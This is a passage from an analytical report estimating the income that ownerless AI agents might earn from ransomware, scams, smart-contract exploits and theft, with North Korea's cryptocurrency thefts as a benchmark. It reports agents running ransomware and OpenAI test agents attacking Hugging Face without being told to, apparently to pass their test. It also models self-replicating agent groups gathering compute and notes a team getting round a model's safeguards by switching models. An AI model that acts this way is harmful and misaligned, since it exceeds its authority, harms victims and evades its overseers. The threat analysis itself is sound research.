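Criminals can also lose money while someone else is holding it. Police dismantled the laundering service AudiA6 in June 2026, according to FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*. CyberScoop reports that another service, E-Note, was taken down after moving over $70 million of criminal money since 2017. Customers of such services could lose their entire balance. Issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, can also freeze them, and often do when they learn of criminal use, according to Chainalysis'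 *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Ransomware groups still rely mainly on bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

### Who pays for failure

Most people who join a ransomware operation may never earn anything from it. Up to 114 of LockBit's 194 affiliates paid thousands to join and never received a ransom, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Affiliates prepared more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, but the records show only about 2,110 victims negotiating at all. Police can also prevent a successful attack from producing a ransom. An FBI tool that unlocked files encrypted by BlackCat let hundreds of victims avoid paying about $99 million in ransoms.

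These failures do not reduce a ransom already collected, but somebody has to pay for the wasted work. LockBit's affiliates paid for it themselves, which is partly why they could demand 80% of each ransom. A group of AI agents that kept the affiliates' share would also have to pay for the inference used in failed attempts.

### Which costs disappear for agents

Replacing staff with AI models would eliminate wages, but the cost of the models can offset most of the saving. Conti's staff cost less than $22,000 a year each on average, while a copy of Kimi K3 costs $15,900 a year and is not a direct substitute for a worker. DeepSeek V4-Pro would save much more, at $2,200 a year, if it were good enough for the work.

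Agents also do not fear prison, so they would need no compensation for that risk, which must add a good deal to what human criminals expect to earn. Two of Martino's partners received four years each. The three men's only known success was a $1.2 million ransom. BlackCat's administrators took 20%, and the men split the rest, about $320,000 each. Volkov got 81 months and agreed to pay at least $9.2 million in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*.

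Agents would still have to pay the people they need to handle money or deal with banks, and those people would charge more because they risk prison. Russian-speaking launderers in London charged significantly higher commissions in the summer of 2024, when police pressure made it difficult to work there.

Being cheated by launderers is probably a bigger problem for agents than for human criminals. Neither can go to court, but a human gang has a reputation and contacts in the business and can threaten violence, so a launderer has much less to fear from keeping an agent's money. Chinese-language launderers rely on "guarantee" platforms, which are marketplaces that offer escrow, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. A third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. Agents could use such a platform too, which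 would help with small deals, but they would then have to trust the platform. There is no good data on how often launderers cheat their customers, so any allowance for it is a guess.

### From $100 million of ransoms to net income

The table starts with $100 million of ransoms and works down to net income, first for a human operator who uses affiliates and then for agents that do every job. "Low" and "high" refer to net income.

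| Millions of dollars | Human operator, low | Human operator, high | Agents, low | Agents, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Affiliates' share | −80 | −65 | 0 | 0 |
| Wages, servers and tools | −10 | −10 | −3 | −1 |
| Laundering | −4 | −1.8 | −20 | −5 |
| Seizures | −2 | −0.7 | −10 | −2 |
| Human helpers and cheating | 0 | 0 | −15 | −3 |
| Net income | 4 | 22.5 | 52 | 89 |

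The operator keeps 20% in the low case, as LockBit did, and 35% in the high case, the most common figure that Gray and colleagues found for Ryuk, Conti's predecessor. Laundering costs 20% of the money the operator or the agents receive in the low case and 5% in the high case, and seizures take 10% and 2%. Affiliates launder their own share and pay for access to victims out of it. The estimate of the agents' spending on servers and tools is based on Conti's reimbursements, which made up between 12% and 29% of its expenses, depending on how much of the mixed $5.4 million one includes. The figures in the row for human helpers and cheating are guesses.

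The agents' net income is before the cost of inference. If the work took 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 running for a year, inference would cost $16 million in total, leaving between $36 million and $73 million. Nobody has measured how many copies the work would take, and failed attacks could raise the number a lot.

Nearly all of the agents' large apparent advantage over the human operator comes from doing the affiliates' work. A human gang that carried out all its own attacks, with no increase in its wage bill, would net $60 million to $83 million on the same assumptions, which is close to the agents' range. Real gangs give up most of the ransom because skilled attackers are scarce and hard to recruit safely. Agents would have an advantage if they were skilled enough, because a group could copy its best attacker instead of hiring another. If they weren't, they would not bring in the $100 million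 in the first place.

Agents might also rent the ransomware and do everything else themselves. Paying 20% of each ransom in rent would reduce their net income to between $38 million and $70 million, before inference costs. They would then depend on a human operator who could cheat them or be arrested.

For later comparisons, 52–89% of gross takings is a fair range for what agents that do every job would keep. A group that took in $50 million, like a leading ransomware operation, would net $26 million to $45 million. The range probably won't hold for crimes other than ransomware. Scams, for instance, have no affiliates who take a fixed 80%, and victims often pay by bank transfer, which banks can sometimes reverse.

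### Large sums and slow payments

It is unclear whether launderers charge proportionally more for large sums. Asia Times reports that they give priority to high-value transfers, and that in late 2025 services dealing in openly criminal cryptocurrency cleared transfers over $10,000, classed as "very large", in an average of 1.6 minutes. Transfers of that size are no guide to the price of laundering $50 million, and the 1.6 minutes covers only the money's time with one service.

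Fixed charges make small sums proportionally more expensive to launder. One vendor added about $4,220 for a long-distance trip, which is 42% of $10,000 but only 0.4% of $1 million. But a theft of $50 million attracts investigators who would ignore a hundred smaller ones, and launderers know this. The fee per dollar therefore probably falls as sums grow, then rises once a sum is large enough to attract attention. No public price list shows where the fee starts to rise. A group that earns its $50 million from many separate ransoms should stay below that point, at least until it combines the money.

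A group could avoid the higher fee by moving its money slowly, but delay is expensive for agents that rent their chips. A thousand copies of Kimi K3 cost about $308,000 a week to run. If ransoms take 12 weeks to become spendable, the group needs a reserve of $3.7 million to keep them running until then.

Even a group with enough reserves loses what the money could have earned. If spending on computing returns $r$ per dollar each quarter, a sum $S$ that arrives $t$ quarters late is worth

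$$\frac{S\,(1 - f)}{(1 + r)^t}$$

today, where $f$ is the laundering fee. Suppose that $r$ is 20%. A dollar laundered at 5% over three months is worth 79 cents, while a dollar sold immediately at a 20% discount is worth 80 cents. The expensive service is then as good a deal as the cheap one, and better if the cheap one takes any longer. A group with no reserves would have to accept an even worse discount, because it would lose its chips if it missed a payment.

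## Whether AI agents would take over existing criminal income or add to it

Agents that do every job themselves might keep 52–89% of their gross takings. Ransomware brought in $820 million in 2025, and agents could either take part of that income from human criminals or increase the total.

One view is that the number of suitable victims limits criminal income. Only so many organisations have money, weak defences and a reason to pay, and human gangs already find most of them. Agents would then mostly displace human criminals. If this is right, more attacks should mean less income per attack, and total income should barely change.

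The other view is that a shortage of skilled labour limits criminal income. Many top ransomware gangs were short of talent in 2023, according to IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*. Criminals also leave many victims alone because an attack would cost more than it brought in. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) argues that AI changes this, because GPT-4 could exploit some known flaws for a few dollars each and attackers can run many attempts in parallel. If so, total criminal income should rise with the number of attacks, and the typical payment should fall as gangs reach poorer victims.

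Suppose a small firm has a 28% chance of paying a $5,000 ransom, so an attack brings in $1,400 on average. Access to the firm costs $439. If the attack takes an employee a month, at Conti's average wage of about $1,800, the gang loses roughly $840. If a copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro could do the job as well as the employee, it would cost about $190 for the month, and the gang would make a profit of about $770.

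### Ransomware in 2025

Claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025, to nearly 8,000, while takings fell 8%. Takings per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%, from roughly $167,000 to $103,000. The fall is a third if we compare the first estimate for each year, which is a fairer comparison.

Fewer than 30% of victims paid, down from 63.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing. The median payment rose 368%, from $12,738 to $59,556. Corsin Camichel, who founded eCrime.ch, the source of the attack count, suggests that attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns". He sees gangs moving towards small and medium-sized firms because they believe these firms pay faster.

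The median payment rose nearly fivefold, but gangs could still have moved towards smaller firms. If the payment rates apply to all claimed attacks, the number of paying victims fell by about a third and the average payment rose by only 36%. The median can rise that much more than the average if most of the small payments disappear, so gangs may have attacked more small firms and collected from fewer of them. The Record instead reports that more gangs concentrated on larger victims, which would also raise the median. Under either explanation, there is little sign of new money from the small victims that cheap labour is supposed to make profitable to attack.

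The attack count is the weakest part of this evidence. It comes from leak sites, where gangs name victims to pressure them. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* suggests that posts may also increase because fewer victims pay, so gangs carry out more of their threats.

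That effect could be large enough to reverse the result. If gangs posted only the victims who refused to pay, the reported payment rates imply that 100 attacks would have produced 36 posts in 2024 and 71 in 2025. Posts would have nearly doubled with the same number of attacks. Since posts rose by only half, under this assumption the number of attacks would have fallen by about a quarter, and takings per attack would have risen. This is an extreme case, and the payment rates are uncertain too, but it shows that the 39% figure is weak evidence.

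Victims may also have stopped paying for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks. Chainalysis credits better incident response and closer attention from regulators, and Arete credits better backups. Police broke up several large gangs, and many of the small ones that replaced them use malware so flawed that victims can sometimes unlock their files without paying.

In earlier years, total ransom payments rose and fell with the number of attacks. IBM reports that payments fell by $416 million in 2022, to $567 million, as attacks dropped, then rose to $1.1 billion in 2023 as attacks surged. Most victims were still paying in those years. Whether AI agents would add to criminal income depends mainly on whether the payment rate collapsed in 2025 because gangs had run out of worthwhile targets or because such targets had become better prepared.

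The market for access to victims' networks looks more like a case of agents taking over existing income. The security firm Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in the price of access to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen login details. The traced income of the brokers who sell access was flat in 2025, so the lower cost of obtaining it seems to have benefited their customers. Extra access may still lead to some extra ransoms. Chainalysis finds that ransom payments tend to rise about 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers.

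### How takings grow with attacks

A simple model covers both views and the cases between them:

$$T = T_0 \left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^e$$

$T_0$ and $A_0$ are total takings and the number of attacks before the agents arrive, and $T$ and $A$ are the same quantities afterwards. The exponent $e$ measures how strongly takings respond to attacks. If $e$ is 0, total takings are fixed, and if $e$ is 1, doubling the attacks doubles them.

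Suppose agents double the number of attacks and carry out half of them, with the same average success as human criminals.

| Millions of dollars a year | $e = 0$ | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total takings | 820 | 1,160 | 1,640 |
| Agents' gross takings | 410 | 580 | 820 |
| Income that human criminals lose | 410 | 240 | 0 |
| New money from victims | 0 | 340 | 820 |
| Agents' net income before inference | 213–365 | 302–516 | 426–730 |

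At this scale, the agents' income changes by a factor of only two depending on whether they take over existing criminal income or add to it. The difference is much larger if agents multiply attacks by ten and carry out nine-tenths of them. Their gross takings would then be $740 million, $2.3 billion or $7.4 billion, depending on how much they add.

High gross takings might still leave little to save. When $e$ is 0.5, an extra attack adds only half the average takings to the total, but the attacker collects the full average, half of which comes out of other criminals' income. Competing groups therefore have a reason to keep attacking long after extra attacks are no longer profitable for criminals as a whole.

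If each claimed attack costs $10,000, including the failed attempts behind it, new attackers would keep joining until average takings per attack fell from $103,000 to $10,000. With $e$ at 0, that would happen at about 82,000 attacks a year. With $e$ at 0.5, it would take about 840,000 attacks, and their total takings and total costs would both be $8.4 billion. Only groups with lower costs or better skills than the rest would make a profit.

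Taken at face value, the 2025 figures imply an $e$ of about −0.2, or almost 0 if one compares first estimates. The rise in 2023 suggests a value well above 0. A range of 0 to 0.5 seems reasonable for ransomware, though it rests on only two years of data.

### Scams that use AI

Evidence from fraud gives more support to the idea that labour limits criminal income. Chainalysis compared cryptocurrency scams with and without visible links to sellers of AI tools. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations took $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the others, and made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. That is about 4.5 times the revenue on nine times the activity, which corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.7.

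This probably overstates what AI contributed. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified AI-linked scams by finding known scammers who had bought AI tools through blockchain payments. Large operations are more likely to have a budget for such tools. A scammer who used a free model, or paid for one by card, would count as having no link to AI. An operation can also grow by taking victims from its rivals, so its returns may be higher than those of the whole market.

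Scam centres are perhaps better evidence, because they ran on very cheap labour before AI agents could do the work. Their bosses buy workers from one another, so an extra worker presumably brings in money, though some of it may be money a rival would otherwise have made.

Business email compromise suggests the opposite. It depends on writing a convincing message, which was one of the first things language models made easier, yet the losses that victims report to the FBI have not grown. The criminals also need a company that is about to make a large payment and a bank account to receive it, and these needs have probably always limited them more than the writing did.

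### What AI-found flaws would earn

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Researchers can copy the blockchain, let an agent attack the copy, and count what it would have stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this with ten models and 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorised attacks, they looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The best models stole $4.6 million from those contracts in simulation, and simulated takings had doubled roughly every 1.3 months over the previous year.

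Thieves had already stolen from all of these contracts, so the $4.6 million measures how well agents could replace human thieves. A second experiment, in October 2025, came closer to measuring new income. Xiao and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run.

That is an average profit of $109 per flaw, before laundering and anything else that happens to the stolen money afterwards. An agent that kept 89% of its takings would have lost $94 per flaw.

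The cost of finding flaws is falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If GPT-5's cost fell by the same proportion, it would be about $520 per flaw, leaving a large profit. But every rival can run the same search, and only one of them can take the money a flaw exposes. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An independent hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

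An exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between revenue and the exploit's complexity, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the value in the $4.6 million test. More searching can uncover a rich contract sooner, but it doesn't increase the amount the contract holds.

Cheap models can already do much of this work. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), which tests agents on real blockchain vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 made $44.7 million in simulated profit. It scored 36.9% on exploits of medium difficulty, against 50.5% for GPT-5.5, and matched GPT-5.5 on easy ones. Because anyone can download DeepSeek V4, the profit from easy exploits is likely to go to whoever looks for them first.

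### Extortion with AI agents

Criminals are already using agents for extortion. In late June 2026, the security firm Sysdig documented what it considers the first case of ransomware run by an AI agent, which it named JadePuffer. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack with no human* (2026) describes an agent that planned and carried out the whole intrusion, and took 31 seconds to work out why a login had failed. But CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the agent did not accomplish every step.

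The agent also failed to save the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. If victims came to expect this from AI attackers, fewer would pay any of them, including those that could restore the data.

In two cases from November, people and agents shared the work of an attack. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the gang behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen login details and left them to work through victims' networks. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes an attack in which a human did some of the work and an agent did the rest. Ransomware gangs were already attacking schools in 2023, so the second case does not show that cheap labour from agents has made poorer victims worth attacking.

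### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known attack by AI agents earned no money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. They were apparently looking for information that would help them pass. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

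*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) estimates that the computing for the attack would have cost $150,000 to $1 million at consumer prices, or roughly $200 to $1,400 per agent. If 28% of victims pay, a gang with the same costs would need an average ransom of $540,000 to $3.6 million to break even, whereas the median ransom is about $60,000.

Agents on this scale are fast but not obviously cheap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours what would have taken a skilled human weeks. Four weeks of a specialist's time at $200,000 a year costs about $15,000, a tenth of the low estimate for the agents. Kudelski Security argues more generally that nobody will spend a million dollars on a ten-thousand-dollar task.

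A group that paid its own bills would probably spend less, because the OpenAI agents had no reason to economise and hundreds of them were working on the same problem. Running Kimi K3 on rented chips costs about a sixth as much per hour as using a hosted Claude Opus 5. If an open-weight model could do the same work, a similar saving would bring the bill to between $24,000 and $160,000.

Cooperation on this scale might also make each agent more productive. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that work together to obtain computing power and add new members. The population $N$ changes according to

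$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the length of one attempt, $p(N)$ is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. Because $p$ rises with $N$, a small group can shrink while a large group of equally capable agents grows.

If the same were true of extortion, a large group could break into well-defended companies that a small one could not, and it would take more per attack. But $p$ can never exceed 1, so this advantage has a limit. Crawley and Tanaka also hold $\kappa$ constant, which means that targets never become scarce, though they acknowledge that scarcity would make $\kappa$ depend on the size of the population. The dispute about criminal income is over whether targets are scarce, so the model shows how returns could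 increase at first, but not that they would keep increasing.

### Defenders, police and human rivals

Defenders can use the same models, sometimes at a much lower cost. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, checking one contract cost $1.22. A developer can check their own contract for that amount before releasing it, whereas a thief has to check about 1,400 contracts to find one with a flaw. Hugging Face used AI to investigate an attack against it, though its security team first had to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands.

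Finding software flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share still means more exploited flaws when more flaws are recorded. If the share holds for both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. But a free supply of new flaws has not led attackers to use a larger fraction of them, which suggests that something other than finding flaws limits what they do. The count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how much money they brought in.

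Police tend to target the kinds of crime that have grown large. In 2025 they increasingly went after services that many gangs share, such as hosting companies that ignore complaints. A large population of AI agents would probably need the same services. Chainalysis finds that this pressure has raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. A tenfold increase in attacks might lead governments to respond more strongly, for example by banning ransom payments, which would reduce the income available to both agents and human criminals.

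Human criminals may be a bigger obstacle to ownerless agents than the police are. The Aur0ra gang can use the same models as an ownerless agent and also has people who can deal with launderers and banks. If AI doubles the number of attacks, human gangs will probably carry out many of the additional ones. If they carry out half of those, ownerless agents would be left with a quarter of all attacks. With $e$ between 0 and 0.5, the agents would gross $205–290 million, or net $107–258 million before paying for inference.

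All ownerless agents would have to share that sum. If they formed ten equal groups, each would net between $11 million and $26 million, and running a thousand copies of Kimi K3 would take $16 million of each group's share. By comparison, 1% of the middle estimate for investment and romance scams is $360 million a year, which is more than the agents' gross takings from ransomware in this example. Agents that were good at gaining people's trust could therefore earn more than agents that were good at hacking.

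## North Korea as a case of illicit income on a strategic scale

North Korea steals more online than any criminal gang, and the governments that track the money say it helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. It is the best-documented case of cybercrime financing a strategic programme, so it is a useful check on this report's earlier estimates. Those were $50 million a year for the gross takings of a leading ransomware operation and, as the high figure for any one organisation, North Korea's $2.0 billion in 2025.

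On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. This brought North Korea's total for the year to $7.4 billion, or 85% of the value stolen in all cryptocurrency hacks. That implies a world total of about $8.7 billion, so the $4.9 billion given earlier as the high estimate for cryptocurrency theft is already out of date.

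North Korea denies any part in the Binance theft. The FBI attributes it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the 2025 Bybit theft, as Lee (2026) reports in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*.

### Thefts by year

Two official bodies have tracked these thefts, alongside the commercial tracing firms. The UN's Panel of Experts monitored sanctions on North Korea until it disbanded, and eleven countries then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. The Panel estimated that North Korea had made up to $2 billion in total from hacking banks and exchanges by 2019, according to The Star (2019).

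The Panel was investigating 17 suspected thefts from 2023 worth $750 million, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN: North Korea's Cyber Theft Over 4 Trillion Won in 6 Years*. The Monitoring Team's report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), puts thefts in 2024 at no less than $1.19 billion. Chainalysis's total for 2025 was $2.02 billion. That was $681 million more than in 2024, according to CryptoPotato's *North Korea Stole Over $2B in Crypto in 2025*, and about 570% more than in 2020, according to BeInCrypto.

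| Year | Stolen | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $0.3 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $0.75 billion | UN Panel of Experts |
| 2024 | $1.2–1.3 billion | Monitoring Team, Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The totals differ partly because it is hard to prove who committed a theft. The Monitoring Team counts only thefts its members could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. Chainalysis's running total had reached $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025*, while TRM Labs' figures imply about $5.4 billion.

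The US State Department also put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, by adding $400 million to the Monitoring Team's count for January to September (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because Chainalysis contributed to the Monitoring Team's report.

Most of the growth in the table since 2024 comes from two thefts rather than from a steady rise. Without the roughly $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit, the 2025 total would have been less than half the 2024 total. The number of incidents fell 74% in 2025.

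The income was just as uneven within 2026. North Korea stole about $577 million by the end of April, according to Roy's *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks*. It stole roughly $460 million over the next six months, if the total includes a September theft of €332.8 million in which it is the suspect, according to Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026). Then, in a single day, it stole six times as much as in the previous ten months combined.

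TRM Labs counts 100 thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion. Five of them account for $9.1 billion, and the other 95 average $39 million, about what a leading ransomware operation collects in a year. If the very large thefts came at random at a rate of five in ten years, any given year would have a 61% chance of having none.

The ten-year average is $1.3 billion a year. For later comparisons, $2.0 billion is therefore still a fair high figure for what one organisation might take in an ordinary year, and $7.4 billion is the record. An organisation could not rely on either amount to cover monthly rent.

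### What North Korea keeps

The Binance theft can also be used to check the estimate that agents doing every job themselves would keep 52–89% of their gross takings. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of the stolen money by 23 November. That is 46% of the theft, compared with the 2–10% assumed earlier for ransomware.

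The difference comes from the size of the theft and what the hackers took. Investigators began freezing funds within minutes, and much of the money was in stablecoins and other assets that somebody could freeze. TRM Labs found that all of the $2.4 billion the attacker still held on 30 October was in assets with no issuer.

North Korea's launderers therefore had between $2.4 billion and about $3.4 billion to launder. The higher figure is everything that had not been frozen by late November. After the 5–20% fees estimated earlier, they would have $1.9–3.2 billion left to spend, or 30–51% of the amount stolen. Even the best case falls just short of the bottom of the range for agents.

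North Korea seems to have kept more of the Bybit money. Security firms say its launderers processed over $1 billion of it, according to COIN360. After the same fees, that would leave at least 55–65% of the theft, near the lower end of the agents' range. But "laundered" here means the coins have passed through services that hide their origin, not that they have been converted into money in a bank.

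That last step is slow for very large sums. Four weeks after the Binance theft, the launderers were still only getting closer to cashing out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). More than $600 million had passed through one exchange service, though the tracing firm Elliptic warns that this may count some coins twice. At that rate of about $21 million a day, moving $3.4 billion would take over five months. The launderers also use other services, so the actual time is probably shorter.

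North Korea may not have to wait. A researcher quoted in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) says TraderTraitor usually hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. A launderer who pays a lump sum will want a large discount, because the coins might later be frozen. If North Korea sold the Binance coins for a lump sum, it could have received much less than 30%.

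North Korea can spend some of this money without converting it to cash. The Monitoring Team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions.

### The remote IT workers

North Korea also sends out programmers who take ordinary remote jobs under false identities. The US Treasury says these schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, as Roy reports. That is two-thirds of the amount the Monitoring Team counted as stolen that year, and the income is probably much steadier because it comes from many separate salaries.

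The Monitoring Team's headcount is hard to reconcile with that sum. It found IT workers in at least eight countries, but the overwhelming majority were in China, where it counted 1,000 to 1,500. If 1,500 people earned all $800 million, they would have averaged over $500,000 each, far too much for an ordinary programming job. At $100,000 a job, the schemes would need 8,000 jobs to bring in that much.

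Some workers may hold several jobs at once, and the Treasury's total may include other income. Many of the workers are probably inside North Korea, since the Monitoring Team describes ministries that run teams at home and abroad.

The $800 million is also a gross figure. The workers keep part of their pay, and the foreigners who lend them identities and bank accounts take a share. If together they kept 10–30%, an assumption rather than an official estimate, the state would receive $560–720 million.

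The IT workers are worth more to the state than their salaries. Garcia reports that some of them got jobs at cryptocurrency companies and used their access to cause large breaches. The Monitoring Team also finds that IT workers carry out hacking operations and increasingly share methods with the hacking units. A low-paid job at a company worth hacking can therefore be more valuable to the state than a well-paid job elsewhere.

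### What the money pays for

The best-known estimate, from the UN Panel's 2024 report, is that cybercrime funds 40% of North Korea's weapons programmes. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* quotes the relevant passage, in which a UN member state told the Panel that 40% of the programmes for weapons of mass destruction "are funded by illicit cybermeans". Some press accounts mistakenly reverse the figure, saying that 40% of the proceeds go to weapons.

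The two readings give very different results. On the correct one,

$$\text{cost of the programmes} = \frac{\text{cybercrime money spent on them}}{0.4}$$

If all of the $750 million stolen in 2023 had gone to weapons and covered 40% of the programmes' cost, the programmes would have cost about $1.9 billion that year. If instead 40% of the stolen money had gone to weapons, that would have been $300 million, and the programmes' total cost could not be calculated from these figures.

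It is unclear how reliable the 40% figure is, because the Panel did not name the state that supplied it, and a government that wants tougher sanctions has a reason to prefer a high number. North Korea does not publish what these weapons cost, so the best available test is whether the implied cost is plausible for an economy of its size. Lee puts the Binance theft at 22% of North Korea's GDP in 2025, which implies an economy of about $29 billion. An analyst cited in CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea* (2026) puts the theft at one-sixth of national income, which implies a national income of about $38 billion.

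| Cybercrime money spent on weapons in a year | Implied cost of the programmes | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| $375 million (half of the 2023 thefts) | $0.9 billion | 2–3% |
| $750 million (all of them) | $1.9 billion | 5–6% |
| $1.55 billion (all of them, plus IT workers at the 2024 level) | $3.9 billion | 10–13% |

The first two rows look believable for a country that puts its armed forces first, and the third is high but possible. The 40% figure is therefore roughly consistent with the thefts, but it could be wrong by a factor of two and still pass this test. An estimate based on the number and price of the missiles would be a more independent check, though prices mean little when the state owns the factories and sets wages.

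A different member state told the Panel that cybercrime brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency. That share is probably lower now. Lee cites an estimate that support for Russia's war in Ukraine has earned North Korea $22 billion since 2022, or about $5 billion a year. Thefts in 2025 and IT workers at their 2024 level would together account for $2.8 billion, about a third of the combined income from all three sources. Including other exports would lower that share.

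The organisation of North Korea's government is better evidence than either percentage that this income pays for weapons. The Monitoring Team found that the ministry running the nuclear weapons programme has its own IT workers to earn foreign currency. The academy that develops missiles sent IT workers to Laos. A company under the munitions department supplied programmers in China while also buying drone components there. Money earned by these bodies can reach weapons programmes in few steps, though nobody outside the country can say how much of it does.

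### What the state supplies

North Korea has stolen billions over a decade while under sanctions, even though investigators could follow the coins on public blockchains. Tracing firms and the FBI identified the culprit in the Binance case within days. Identifying thieves does them little harm if nobody can reach them. North Korea's thieves depend on things that ownerless agents would not have.

Territory is probably the most important difference between North Korea and AI agents. Foreign police cannot arrest a hacker in Pyongyang, but every provider that hosted the agents would be under some government's authority, however widely they copied themselves.

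North Korea also has people working for it abroad, and China tolerates them. The Monitoring Team names helpers in China, Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and at least fifteen Chinese banks that North Korea used to launder money. Some of the Team's members had given China most of this information, including names, in 2024. A group of AI agents could also hire launderers, but it could not count on a government to leave them alone.

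A state can train hackers for years before they steal anything, and it can leave the stolen money alone until investigators lose interest. The hackers who took $285 million from the trading platform Drift in April moved the coins and then left them largely untouched, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*. AI agents that waited six months to spend stolen money would need $8 million in reserve to keep a thousand copies of Kimi K3 running.

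North Korea's advantage in spending the money may be even greater. It already has the laboratories, the factories and a workforce that it pays in its own currency, so it needs dollars mainly for imports. Agents trying to get a better model would have to buy nearly everything at world prices, competing with some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing power alone, which is more than either estimate of North Korea's whole economy.

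### Limits that agents would not share

Agents would be better placed than North Korea in other ways. North Korea selects children gifted in mathematics and science, trains them for three to five years and sends the best to elite universities. Successful thieves receive cash and apartments, according to Cyprus Mail's *Binance heist exposes North Korea's elite hacker army* (2026). Agents could instead copy their best hacker. They also would not need to post workers abroad, whereas North Korea relies heavily on Chinese infrastructure for its IT work.

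This would matter most if a shortage of hackers were limiting North Korea's thefts, which its record gives reason to doubt. In 2025 it carried out about a quarter as many thefts as the year before but stole 51% more in total. Its thefts seem to be limited more by the number of companies that hold billions in cryptocurrency than by the number of people able to attack them. More hackers might break into the next such company sooner, but they would not increase the number of companies worth attacking.

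Deception is a more promising use of extra labour. In November, the FBI blamed North Korea for a scheme that used hijacked accounts and fake video calls to steal over $400 million in 18 months, or about $270 million a year. Greig reports that each victim's contacts supplied new targets. The scheme could therefore grow as long as North Korea had people to run the conversations, and AI agents could run thousands at once.

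North Korea can use AI as well. Lee reports that TRM Labs said in April its analysts had begun to suspect North Korean hackers of doing so. If so, agents would face a rival with similar tools and state backing.

Thieves without state backing may be a better guide to what agents could earn. Thieves other than North Korea stole about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis, and about $1.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to TRM Labs. The two firms count differently, so the small fall means little, but there is no sign that other thieves' takings grew as North Korea's did. A group of agents that took a tenth of the other thieves' total would gross about $130 million a year, one-tenth of North Korea's annual average over the decade.

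## What AI agents could earn from legitimate online work

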